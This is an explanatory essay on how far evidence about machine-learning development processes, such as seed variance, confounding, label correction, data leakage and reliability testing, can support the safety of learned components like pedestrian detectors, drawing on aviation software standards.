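- *Order Matters* (2026) tested four detectors on a large collection of everyday photographs, with three seeds each. Average precision, the combined score from the stop-sign example, had standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 points around averages of 49 to 53.
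- *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports an average of 51.46 for five versions of a detector trained on street scenes, with a spread of 0.82 points.
- *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) covers detectors that learn from only a few examples. Over eight data sets, the standard deviation between three seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. For a data set of lacrosse pictures, the three scores were 24.10, 11.02 and 13.24.

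The first two results are reassuring about overall quality when training data are plentiful. But their combined scores cannot show whether the versions missed the same number of pedestrians.

Rare dangerous events are harder to compare between runs. *MOVER* (2026) describes a system that plans a car's movements. Its developers trained it with three seeds and tested it in simulation on 220 routes per seed. In one run, the car hit a pedestrian on one route. If the routes were independent, that result would be compatible with a true collision rate from about 0.01% to 2.5%. Two versions could differ greatly in how often they hit pedestrians, and three tests of this size might not show it. For another benchmark, the developers give a single value per design and warn readers not to interpret small differences between separately trained models.

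A spread measured from only a few runs is uncertain. For the Greek models, three runs gave an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Much of the recent evidence relies on three to five runs, so it is more reliable for showing that models differ than for showing by how much.

### What stays stable, and what averaging can do

Some processes do yield models of predictable quality. *Eddeep* (2026) reports on six versions of a network that corrects distortions in brain scans. Their best error scores varied by 0.44%. The seed mainly affected how long the network took to start improving, which was 4 to 12 passes through the data for most versions and 47 for one. Stopping every run after 30 passes would have left that one barely trained, so the consistency depended on training for long enough.

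Models from the same process can also have similar internal structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a small language model responds to different kinds of text and found much the same large-scale pattern with four random seeds, but examined only one of them closely.

Part of the apparent variation between models also comes from testing them on a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* estimates how much of the spread would remain with an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the smaller version of BERT, the standard deviation fell from 0.80% to 0.21%, so most of the spread came from the limited test set. For the larger version, it fell only from 2.24% to 2.08%, which means most of the spread reflected real differences between the models.

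How closely models from the same process agree seems to depend largely on how firmly the training data determine the right answer. In a physics study, *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), models from different runs agreed closely when trained on all the data, but when the researchers left out the data for one size of simulated system, the models' predictions for that size spread out. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models agree more reliably about common words than about rare ones.

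If the same holds for pedestrian detectors, different versions should agree about an adult crossing the road in daylight but disagree about someone crouching beside a car at night. Cases like the second have little effect on an average score but may add a great deal to the risk. A team that collected more images of such cases could expect better and more consistent detectors.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that larger language models came back into agreement faster late in training, while the smaller ones never did. This suggests scale may help, but the two outliers at the largest size in PolyPythias are a reason for caution. Evidence about very large models is scarce because repeating their training is expensive. van der Wal and colleagues could not afford to go beyond 410 million parameters (adjustable weights), and they mention a set of ten models with seven billion parameters whose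 intermediate versions remain unpublished.

Developers can also combine several models. In the street-scene study, averaging the outputs of the five detectors raised the score from 51.46 to 54.29. *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology* (2025) proposes a form of model averaging to reduce the large differences between runs of models that analyse tissue images. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one random seed, but a car that runs five detectors needs about five times the computing power.

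A majority vote cannot correct errors that most of the models share. A vote among McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies would still miss the 526 standard questions that every copy answered incorrectly. On swapped sentences, the copies' average accuracy was 19%. A majority vote is right only when more than half the copies are right, so it could be right on at most 38% of those sentences, which is worse than the best single copy.

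### Outcome data for whole processes

The experiments above repeat one training procedure, but a development process also includes data collection, reviews, deployment and monitoring. Knowing whether teams with better development processes produce better models would be more informative, but the available data on this question are mostly opinions.

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, collected 29 recommended practices from research papers, company reports and blogs. They asked practitioners how fully their teams followed these practices and whether the teams saw benefits in agility, software quality, team effectiveness and traceability. The analysis used 313 responses.

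Serban and colleagues fitted an equation to predict each benefit from the relevant practices. The equations accounted for between 75% and 98% of the variation in the answers. The figures were lower when the researchers fitted equations to part of the data and tested them on the rest. For software quality, the share fell from 95% to 71%, although more flexible methods raised it to about 90%.

These numbers describe how one set of answers relates to another set from the same people. Someone who thinks highly of their team may well answer both favourably. Some questions also overlap. The highest figure, 98%, is for team effectiveness, which the survey defines as experts with different skills collaborating efficiently. One of the four practices used to predict it is communicating and collaborating with team members from other disciplines. A close relationship between those answers is weak evidence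 of what the practice achieves.

Serban and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is that they measured perceived effects and have not established that these reflect actual ones. None of the four benefits is an error rate, so a team could be agile, produce well-organised software and trace every prediction to its source while its detector missed too many pedestrians.

The most widely adopted practice in the survey was to capture the training objective in a metric that is easy to measure and understand. This is sensible, but the experiments with BERT show that models from the same process can differ in ways such a metric doesn't measure. None of the 29 practices is to retrain the chosen model with different seeds and compare the results.

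That advice does appear in CRISP-ML(Q), a process model that researchers at Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin developed from an older standard for data mining. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, divide the work into six phases:

1. business and data understanding
2. data preparation
3. modelling
4. evaluation
5. deployment
6. monitoring and maintenance

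For each phase, they identify risks and suggest ways to reduce them. They recommend checking both the average performance and its variance over several seeds, and they call reporting only the best result a common but dubious practice. A team that followed this advice would learn how much its models differ on whatever it chose to measure.

Studer and colleagues offer no data on whether teams that use CRISP-ML(Q) produce better models. They say that practical experience and the scientific literature support its methods. They also cite surveys in which 75% to 85% of machine-learning projects failed to meet their sponsors' expectations. These failure rates are a reason to want a better process, but the paper does not compare them with the rate for projects that used CRISP-ML(Q). Studer and colleagues expect early quality checks to save more than they cost, but they do not measure this. They state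 twice that they did not design the process for safety-critical systems, so a manufacturer could not reasonably cite compliance with it as evidence that a pedestrian detector is safe.

Anyone who collects the missing outcome data will have to allow for variation between runs. Two lacrosse detectors that came from the same process with different seeds scored 24.10 and 11.02. If a researcher had taken these detectors from two different teams, the first team's process would have looked more than twice as good.

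## Why a correlation is not enough, and what causal evidence would be

Comparing many models from each process would average out chance differences between training runs, but it would not remove confounders such as a team's skill.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway find a common argument for safety-critical software standards unconvincing, namely that industries which use them, such as aviation, have good safety records. Careful developers may both conform to a standard and build safe software, so their care could explain the record even if the standard contributed nothing.

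They add that nobody has measured the correlation, and that it would be hard to measure accurately. Many systems do not run for long enough to show how often very rare accidents happen. Companies may have followed several versions of a standard over the years, and anecdotes about lenient assessors suggest that conformance is judged more strictly in some places than in others. The studies of process maturity and of the C-130J's code measured defects and anomalies rather than accidents.

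### A process that does nothing

Suppose 1,000 teams each build a pedestrian detector, and a team succeeds if its detector stays within the permitted miss rate. Half of the teams are skilled. Of the skilled teams, 80% adopt a rigorous process, and 90% succeed with or without it. Of the other teams, 20% adopt the process, and 50% succeed with or without it.

| | Teams with the process | Successes | Teams without it | Successes |
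|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled teams | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Other teams | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All teams | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

The process has no effect. The gap of 24 percentage points in the bottom row arises because 80% of the teams with the process are skilled, compared with 20% of those without it. A researcher who saw only that row would credit the process with the gap, and chance could hardly explain one that large among 1,000 teams.

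Now suppose a regulator makes the process compulsory. All 1,000 teams use it, and 450 skilled teams and 250 others succeed. The success rate among users falls from 82% to 70%, but the rate for all teams stays at 70%, so the teams have gained nothing from the added expense. An observer who followed only the teams using the process would see a decline and might wrongly blame careless assessors.

Real processes probably do some good, but the raw gap is a poor measure of how much. If the process raised the success rate of the less skilled teams from 50% to 60%, the bottom row would be 84% and 58%, almost the same as before. Making this version compulsory would raise the overall success rate only from 71% to 75%.

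A researcher who knew which teams were skilled could compare teams of equal skill and discover that the original process had no effect. In practice, researchers have to use a stand-in for skill, such as years of experience. Suppose the stand-in correctly labels 80% of skilled teams and 80% of unskilled teams. Among teams labeled skilled, the success rates are about 88% with the process and 70% without it. Among teams labeled unskilled, they are 70% with it and 52% without it. Matching teams this way reduces the false advantage only from 24 percentage points to about 18.

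Harter and colleagues took a similar precaution by checking team size, experience and turnover in their study of defect severity. Such checks are worthwhile, but a company's records are more likely to include a team's size than how carefully it worked.

### What a stable correlation is good for

Defenders of process evidence can accept all of this and still use a correlation. A car maker choosing between finished detectors needs to know which will work, but doesn't need to know why. In the example, a detector has an 82% chance of being acceptable if its team has the process and a 58% chance if not. The car maker should prefer the detector from the team with the process, even though the process did nothing to improve it.

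Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain such figures for aircraft software. One is to ask certifiers to consider 100 systems that had met a particular group of DO-178C objectives, and to estimate how many would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The other is to look at how many such systems have been in use without ever failing that way. If the answer were one failure in 100, an assessor would have reason to give the next system a 99% chance of never failing that way. This would hold whether the objectives had removed the flaws or only careful companies had managed to meet them. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses. A certifier's estimate is an opinion, and a system that has not failed yet may still contain a flaw.

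A regulator can also use the correlation to keep weak teams out. Graydon and Holloway list this among the ways a standard might "work": it may be a barrier that only incompetent developers struggle to cross. In the example, banning detectors from teams without the process would raise the share of acceptable detectors on the market from 70% to 82%. The ban would also exclude 100 skilled teams, and its benefit would disappear once the excluded teams learned to follow the process without becoming more skilled.

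All these uses depend on the new component coming from the same population as the old ones. That population can change while the standard stays the same. Daniels quotes Rushby's worry that outsourcing and other changes in the aircraft industry may be reducing the experience and safety culture that helped to keep aircraft software safe. If so, a new certificate could be a worse predictor of safety than an identical old one.

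### Mandating, changing or moving a process

Someone who wants to intervene, most obviously by making the process compulsory, needs to know what effect the process itself has. The worked example may even overstate the benefit of compulsion, because it assumes that reluctant teams follow the process as faithfully as volunteers.

Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, give reasons to doubt that assumption, drawing on years of experience at a centre that assesses companies' processes. They report that managers tend to see conformance as a way to add commercial value to a product, and hardly as a way to keep a project under control. Engineers who have to produce many documents often write them late, "to show to inspectors". An auditor may find nothing wrong with a design document written after the code, even though it cannot have guided the programmers.

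Companies that want to cut costs argue that some DO-178B objectives are unnecessary. Daniels warns that if engineers do not know why the standard works, they could drop something that matters and cause an accident. A correlation between the whole standard and safety cannot show which objectives are necessary, because every compliant team at a given level has to meet the same ones. The safety record would look the same whether all 66 objectives at Level A were essential or only six were.

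To apply a process to a new technology, we need to know how the process works. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a rule against most backward branches, which are jumps to an earlier point in a program. The rule might have prevented errors in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, but it cannot apply to software in most modern languages. They also think a standard might work better for past systems than for new ones with more complex functions or more autonomy.

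If code inspection makes aircraft safer because reviewers find bad logic in the code, it will do little for a neural network. If much of the benefit comes from making engineers discuss what the software is supposed to do, some of it may carry over to learned components. The aviation record does not help an engineer decide between these explanations.

### Three kinds of causal evidence

The most direct causal evidence comes from a randomised comparison, in which researchers decide by lot which teams use a process. The two groups then end up roughly equal in skill, care and funding, even if nobody can measure skill or care. In the worked example, both groups would succeed about 70% of the time. Researchers who cannot assign processes can match teams on what they can measure, with the weakness described above.

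Researchers can also demonstrate a mechanism, by showing that a step removes a particular kind of defect and that the defect causes failures. Graydon and Holloway mention experiments in which researchers plant defects in source code and count how many of them inspectors find. Knowing that a step is necessary does not show that the whole process works. If a team loses track of which version of the program it tested, its test results are worthless, so a good standard should require version control. But a standard could address every known problem of this sort and still fail, because its requirements are too weak or because of some other problem that nobody has recognised yet.

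A dose-response pattern is a third kind of evidence. If doing more of a step reliably leads to better results, the step is more likely to be the cause. But the researcher has to control how much of the step each team does. When teams decide for themselves how many reviews to hold, skilled teams may hold more, and the pattern is then no better evidence of causation than the original correlation.

### The experiments proposed in 2014

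Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on 13 May 2014 to work out how researchers could obtain such evidence about software standards, and described it in a NASA memorandum (Graydon and Holloway, 2015). In their view, relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data. The participants' papers proposed studies but reported no results from them.

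Daniels wanted to compare the levels of DO-178B by applying them to existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify the software to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C, then do the additional work for Level B and finally for Level A. The researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent.

This is practical, but the comparison between Levels D and C has the same flaw as the comparison between teams with and without a process. If the second team found more defects, it might simply be better at finding them. Randomly assigning several teams to each level would solve that. The experiment would also not test the development half of the standard, because the programmers would have written the software before anyone applied DO-178B to it.

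Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, chose a single practice. Standards often assume that developers make fewer mistakes if they express requirements more formally, for example in mathematical notation instead of free text. Many case studies confirm that people find errors when they formalise requirements, but Habli and Rae list five possible reasons:

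- the precision of the new notation
- the act of rewriting the requirements in any different form
- the expertise of the people who do it
- the time they spend
- the automated tools they use

If rewriting itself exposes the errors, a company could get the benefit by rewriting its requirements in plain English, without paying for specialists in formal methods.

Habli and Rae would ask participants to rewrite a set of requirements and would count the distinct problems each one found. The researchers would vary all five factors, and would accept a factor as a cause if increasing it improved performance independently of the others. Even two settings for each factor would give 32 combinations to test. To keep the design fair, they would recruit a "champion" for each explanation, someone who already believed in it, and ask the champions to agree on the task. The first participants would probably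 be students.

The researchers acknowledge that this design could miss a factor that helps in small amounts and stops helping in large ones. They also note that the result could depend on which requirements they chose, because formal notation might be good at exposing subtle errors but no better than ordinary rewriting at exposing obvious ones. Finally, if a standard works because of how its practices combine, testing them one at a time will not reveal it.

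McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accident rates, partly because engineers' skills, management, tools and resources all affect the outcome. He would instead test whether each higher integrity level reduces uncertainty about the software more than the level below. Experts could start by reviewing the standards on paper. If that went well, researchers could run an experiment, perhaps with students, and then turn to company data. He speculates that some standards, including one for railway software, would fail.

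McDermid's test treats the integrity level as a dose, so it is a useful check on the grading of rigour. But it measures how much people know about the software, not how often the software fails. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, an experiment could use failures as its outcome.

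Recruiting suitable people may be the greatest obstacle to experiments. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, wanted to test whether regulators can judge a safety argument that does not rely on compliance with a standard, but thought it very unlikely that enough regulators would take part to give a statistically significant result. Graydon and Holloway suggest that employers could let staff volunteer for experiments, much as they let staff review technical papers. They also suggest that a trusted broker could anonymise company data before researchers see them.

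### Retraining with one step changed

Machine learning makes some of these experiments much easier. A researcher can train a model, then train it again with one step changed and everything else the same. The same people run both versions, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result.

*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) reports a comparison of this kind for label checking. The researchers corrected the labels for 7,601 training images from KAIST, a collection of street scenes in which some pedestrians had no label and some labels were wrong. With the corrected labels, the same detector's miss rate fell from 11.63% to 7.45%, a relative reduction of 36%. For daytime images, the relative reduction was 24%.

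Chance can still affect such a comparison, because models trained on identical labels also differ. If miss rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a researcher would need about 17 runs with each set of labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall. Variation of that size would be unlikely to explain a fall of more than four points, even between single runs.

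A comparison also needs a trustworthy measure of the outcome. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) discovered this with Caltech, another collection of street scenes. The original annotators had marked pedestrians in only some frames of each video, and software had filled in the rest by assuming that people move in straight lines. People bob up and down as they walk, so many of the boxes around them were slightly out of place. Zhang and colleagues corrected the labels, then trained the same type of detector on the original set and on the corrected one.

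They then measured overlap, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives each detector's median overlap for the pedestrians it found, and the result for another detector trained on a separate data set, INRIA.

| Training labels | Overlap with the original test labels | Overlap with the corrected test labels |
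|---|---|---|
| Caltech, original | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Caltech, corrected | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| INRIA | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Anyone who had only the original test labels would have concluded that correcting the training labels made the detector worse. The detector trained on the original labels had learned to put its boxes slightly out of place, which raised its score on the original test labels. The INRIA detector had learned from neither set of Caltech labels, and its boxes matched the corrected ones better, which suggests that the corrected test is more trustworthy.

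This is good evidence of a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues identified a specific defect in the labels, removed it, and saw an improvement in the detector's box placement, which is what that defect should affect. The overlap figures cover only the pedestrians the detector found, so they do not show whether it missed fewer.

Problems with test labels are still common. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four popular image datasets. The number of labelled objects in KITTI's street scenes rose by 60%. Many of the additions were small or partly hidden, or lay in areas that the original annotators had deliberately set aside. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that the new annotators identified with high confidence, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original total.

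Penquitt and colleagues found that detectors' scores depended heavily on the labels used, but that their ranking stayed largely the same. Researchers can therefore often trust an imperfect test to show which of two training procedures is better, even when they cannot trust the miss rate it gives for either. The Caltech results show that there are exceptions, which are likely when the training labels and the test labels share a flaw.

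In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) carefully tested the effect of data cleaning more generally. They took 14 data sets with five kinds of error, such as duplicates and missing values, and trained seven types of model with and without cleaning. They repeated each comparison on several random divisions of the data, classed the effect of cleaning as positive, negative or insignificant, and corrected for the large number of comparisons.

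The study is limited as evidence about pedestrian detectors. Its data sets were tables of records, not images. Only one contained real labelling mistakes, so the researchers created artificial ones in four others by changing 5% of the labels in some or all of the classes. Real mistakes are rarely so evenly spread. An annotator is more likely to overlook pedestrians who are far away or half hidden, and they are also hard to detect automatically.

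### An experiment on the engineers

Retraining cannot test steps that work through people, such as training staff or reminding them of a risk. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran a randomised experiment on such steps. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs to predict people's mathematics test scores from biographical details. They compared the predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people who were not in the training data.

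The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, and a second group received representative data. The other two groups received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. One of these two also received a short, plain guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

Better data reduced bias. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more strongly to incentives when they had better data. An experiment that only retrained a fixed program on better data would have missed that third. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias.

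The guide is the closest thing in the experiment to a written process requirement, and its results were mixed. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow it, so the group given the guide wrote worse programs than the group given only the reminder. The success of the engineers who understood the guide is not enough reason for a regulator to make it compulsory, because they were not chosen at random and may have been more skilled to begin with. The same doubt applies to teams that volunteer for a rigorous process. The comparison between whole groups, in which the guide did worse, is not open to this doubt.

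The experiment shows that researchers can test process steps on working engineers, but it has limited relevance to safety. About 80% of the participants were attending a university bootcamp, and for them the task was graded homework. No participant was building a safety-critical system or expecting an audit, either of which might have made them read the guide more carefully. The four-page summary also gives the direction of most effects but not their size.

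### From an average effect to one component

Suppose a large randomised trial showed that a process raised the share of acceptable pedestrian detectors from 50% to 80%. That would be a good reason for a regulator to require the process. But one in five detectors built with the process would still be unacceptable, even though their developers had followed it as faithfully as the others.

The trial would not show whether the process had caused some teams to fail. Out of every 100 teams, the process might have helped 30 succeed that would otherwise have failed, and harmed none. Or it might have helped 40 succeed and caused 10 others to fail, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent looking for difficult images. Either way, the success rate would rise from 50% to 80%. Each team builds its detector either with the process or without it, so nobody can observe how the same team would have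 done otherwise.

Likewise, the KAIST result is a good reason for a team to check its labels, but the team cannot work out its own detector's miss rate from it.

A process would need a much stronger property than a good average effect to support a conclusion about every component. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, proposes trying to prove such a property as a theorem: if software conforms to a standard, then it is correct. She compares certification to abstraction, a technique for checking a program by analysing a simpler version of it. For example, the signs of two numbers are enough to tell whether their product is positive. This abstraction is sound, meaning that any conclusion drawn from the signs holds for the numbers themselves.

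Certification would be sound in the same sense if every program that met the objectives were correct. Wiels points out that people have found bugs in certified software, so certification as practised is not sound. She cannot tell whether the objectives are too weak or the teams did not do enough to meet them. A standards committee could in principle strengthen weak objectives. But if the teams' work fell short, the certificates were mistaken, and stricter objectives would help only if assessors became better at noticing when a team had not met them.

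## What testing can establish and what process evidence adds

The average effect of a process can help a regulator decide whether to require it. An engineer who needs to know whether one particular detector is good enough can test that detector, and a short calculation gives the number of tests required. The strictest limits in aviation would require far more tests than any programme could run, and engineers have relied most on process evidence for those limits. Whether they can rely on it in the same way for a learned component depends largely on whether anyone can believe that the component never fails.

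### How many tests are enough

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each demand, meaning each occasion of use. If the demands are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The engineer chooses n so that a component this bad would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95% confidence that the component's failure probability is below a small value p, the engineer needs to run about 3/p tests without a failure.

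| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million |

The 95% means that a component exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this component is good, which also depends on how likely the component was to be good before testing.

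The first row uses SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians. If a detector finds all 42 pedestrians in a test, it passes, and the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 7%. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% meets the requirement but would pass this test only about 12% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses. If a detector misses at most 56 pedestrians out of 1,000, the engineer can make the same claim, and a detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 83% of the time. Ordinary testing can therefore settle whether a detector meets a limit like SMIRK's.

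Rushby considers it feasible to measure software reliability this way down to a failure probability of about one in 10,000. The method is impractical for the limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one per billion hours. To have 95% confidence that the software meets that limit, the engineer would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would still take about 340 years.

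### What the bound assumes

The calculation requires that demands be independent and represent real use, and that the component stay the same. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software rarely satisfies these conditions. They imagine a program that counts its own runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows, on run 65,536. After 65,535 correct runs, an engineer would have great confidence in a program that is certain to fail on the next one. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

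Daniels and Tudor both work for software safety companies, and Tudor's company sells a tool for the mathematical verification they recommend instead. Their examples are sound but apply unevenly to learned components. The counter is a problem because the program carries data over from earlier runs. They accept that the calculation may be valid for a simple safety interlock with no memory, and a network that classifies one image at a time is similar in this respect. The leap-day example is a more serious warning, because a detector tested only from March to November may never have processed an image of falling snow.

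Test images for a detector can also lack independence. Suppose a team tests on 3,000 images that show 300 pedestrians ten times each. If the detector finds each pedestrian in either all ten images or none, the team has in effect run 300 tests. A perfect score supports an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, ten times the limit that 3,000 independent images would support.

The bound also applies only to the version the team tested. Daniels and Tudor distinguish a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing from one that failed ten times and was repaired ten times, even though neither has a known defect. A team that retrains its detector after a bad test has a new model, and the earlier results don't establish the new model's miss rate.

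### When a test result is worthless

An engineer can satisfy the formula and still learn nothing about the component if the test data are wrong. The best-documented problem is data leakage, in which a flaw in how people collect, prepare or use data makes a model look better than it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reviewed papers that had found such errors in research based on machine learning. They counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, on the project website Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its update of May 2024. It groups leakage into three families:

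- The researchers do not keep the training and test data fully separate, for example because the same case appears in both.
- The model uses information that it should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer.
- The test data come from a different population than the one the researchers make claims about.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was on civil war prediction, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found leakage in every paper that made this claim. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, the model's inputs included stand-ins for the outcome. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

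Leakage could have the same effect on a pedestrian detector. Suppose it misses 10% of unfamiliar pedestrians but only 1% of those in its training images, and 60% of the test images are near-copies of training images. Its measured miss rate will be about 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%, which is well within SMIRK's limit. Adding more test images of the same kind would make the 4.6% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the 10% miss rate for unfamiliar pedestrians.

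The list of 648 papers includes only cases where somebody looked for errors and found them, so it does not show how common leakage is. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in one on law. The survey also covers only scientific research, not engineering products. A car maker may have stronger reasons than an academic to find out how well its detector performs, but it also has reasons to want it to pass.

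This is the clearest case for the support claim. Kapoor and Narayanan report that nobody could have caught the civil-war errors by reading the papers, because the errors lay in how the researchers had handled the data. They propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet", in which they must argue specifically that each kind of leakage is absent. AMLAS's assurance claim points serve a similar purpose in a safety case. Princeton University adds that such a sheet cannot stop people from making false claims, and that others can verify it only if they can rerun the analysis.

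An assessor who distrusts the records can sometimes search for duplicates or test the detector on newly collected images instead. New images remove doubts about duplicates, but the assessor then has to trust whoever decided where and when to take them. A confidence interval does not resolve either doubt. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes the integrity of evidence, which includes its statistical precision, from its validity. A leaked test can give a very precise result that is not valid.

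### Putting numbers on the remaining doubts

Some researchers try to include doubts about a test in the calculation. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It fails dangerously if it overlooks a sign without warning that it may be wrong. They want 99.99% confidence that the probability of such a failure is below the required limit of 0.002.

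With 100,000 representative images and perfect labels, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, but the threshold is set lower to reduce the chance that a component over the limit passes by luck.

The car might also cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues suppose that the component will face such conditions with probability 0.0005. Since nobody can test it on every situation outside its intended use, they assume that it will always fail there. The tests then have to show a failure probability of at most:

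(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

For the same 100,000 images, this reduces the permitted number of missed signs to about 106. A quarter of the original limit now covers untested conditions. The 0.0005 figure comes partly from data on where cars have driven, but Kläs and colleagues say that it usually also requires expert judgement.

They keep process evidence out of this calculation. Their safety case has two branches. In one, developers argue that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the other, developers use evidence from specification, testing and operation to argue that the component meets its numerical target. Careful construction is necessary to reach the target, but they do not accept it as evidence that the component has done so.

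Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate testing from process evidence less strictly in a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Their template for a learned sensor bases confidence both on real and simulated trials and on how people developed and verified the sensor. Assessors also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or poorly supported, and the developers have to answer them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out that methods for calculating a single number for overall confidence need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, which people usually have to supply by judgement.

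### Software that may be fault-free

Aviation authorities accept software even when no feasible amount of testing could show that it meets its required failure rate. Rushby and colleagues explain why this can be reasonable by expressing their idea of fault-free software as a formula.

Let P be the probability that the program is fault-free, and f the probability that it fails on a given demand if it is not. The chance that it survives n independent demands is:

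P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. The table gives the result for f = 0.0001, which is about the lowest failure probability that testing can establish.

| Demands | Chance of no failure if P = 0.9 | Chance of no failure if P = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.937 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 0.900 | 0.00005 |

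If an engineer ignores the possibility that the program is fault-free, a 90% chance of surviving 100,000 demands requires f to be about one in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 2.8 million failure-free tests. An assessor who already has good grounds for believing that the program is fault-free with probability P = 0.9 can claim at least the same chance of survival without those tests.

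Operating experience can raise the estimate above P. Rushby and colleagues count each flight as one demand and note that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 demands, while all the aircraft of one type may fly up to a billion times. They suggest that certifiers in effect judge only whether the software will survive its first six months in a small fleet. If it does, those flights become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. When P is 0.9 and the software has survived a tenth of the planned flights, its chance of surviving the rest is at least about 0.93, whatever the value of f.

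The theory also gives the number of tests that assurance work can replace. Rushby observes that the probability of failure on a demand is at most the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that imperfect software fails. Engineers in Britain have traditionally tested nuclear protection systems to show a failure probability of one in 10,000. If verification gave them 90% confidence that the software was perfect, their tests would need to show a failure probability of only one in 1,000. By the earlier formula, that takes about 3,000 failure-free tests instead of 30,000.

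This substitution is limited, and it has a drawback. The figure of one in 10,000 is now an average over two possibilities: a 90% chance that the software will never fail, and a 10% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. But the engineers will operate one program, and only one of these possibilities is true of it. They also can't credit all of that 90% to process evidence, because verification includes analysis of the program itself.

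Rushby applies the same rule to the aviation safety record and offers two interpretations. The first is that software has caused no accidents because DO-178B makes the chance of imperfection lower than one in a billion. The second is that the real failure rate is about one in ten million, as several serious incidents suggest. In that case, the manufacturers' extensive testing of whole aircraft, for which they claim no credit, might account for a factor of 1,000, and DO-178B for a factor of 10,000. Rushby says he does not know which interpretation is true.

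### Components that are known to err

The last column of the table applies to a component that certainly has faults, such as a detector known to miss some pedestrians. P is then zero, so the chance of survival depends only on f, which the engineer has to measure.

A defender of the theory can reply that "fault-free" need not mean free of all errors. Rushby calls software perfect if it never causes a safety failure, however long it operates, and he judges this against the safety claims for the whole system rather than the software's own specification. By this definition, a detector could miss a pedestrian in some images and still be fault-free if it always recognised her in time for the car to stop.

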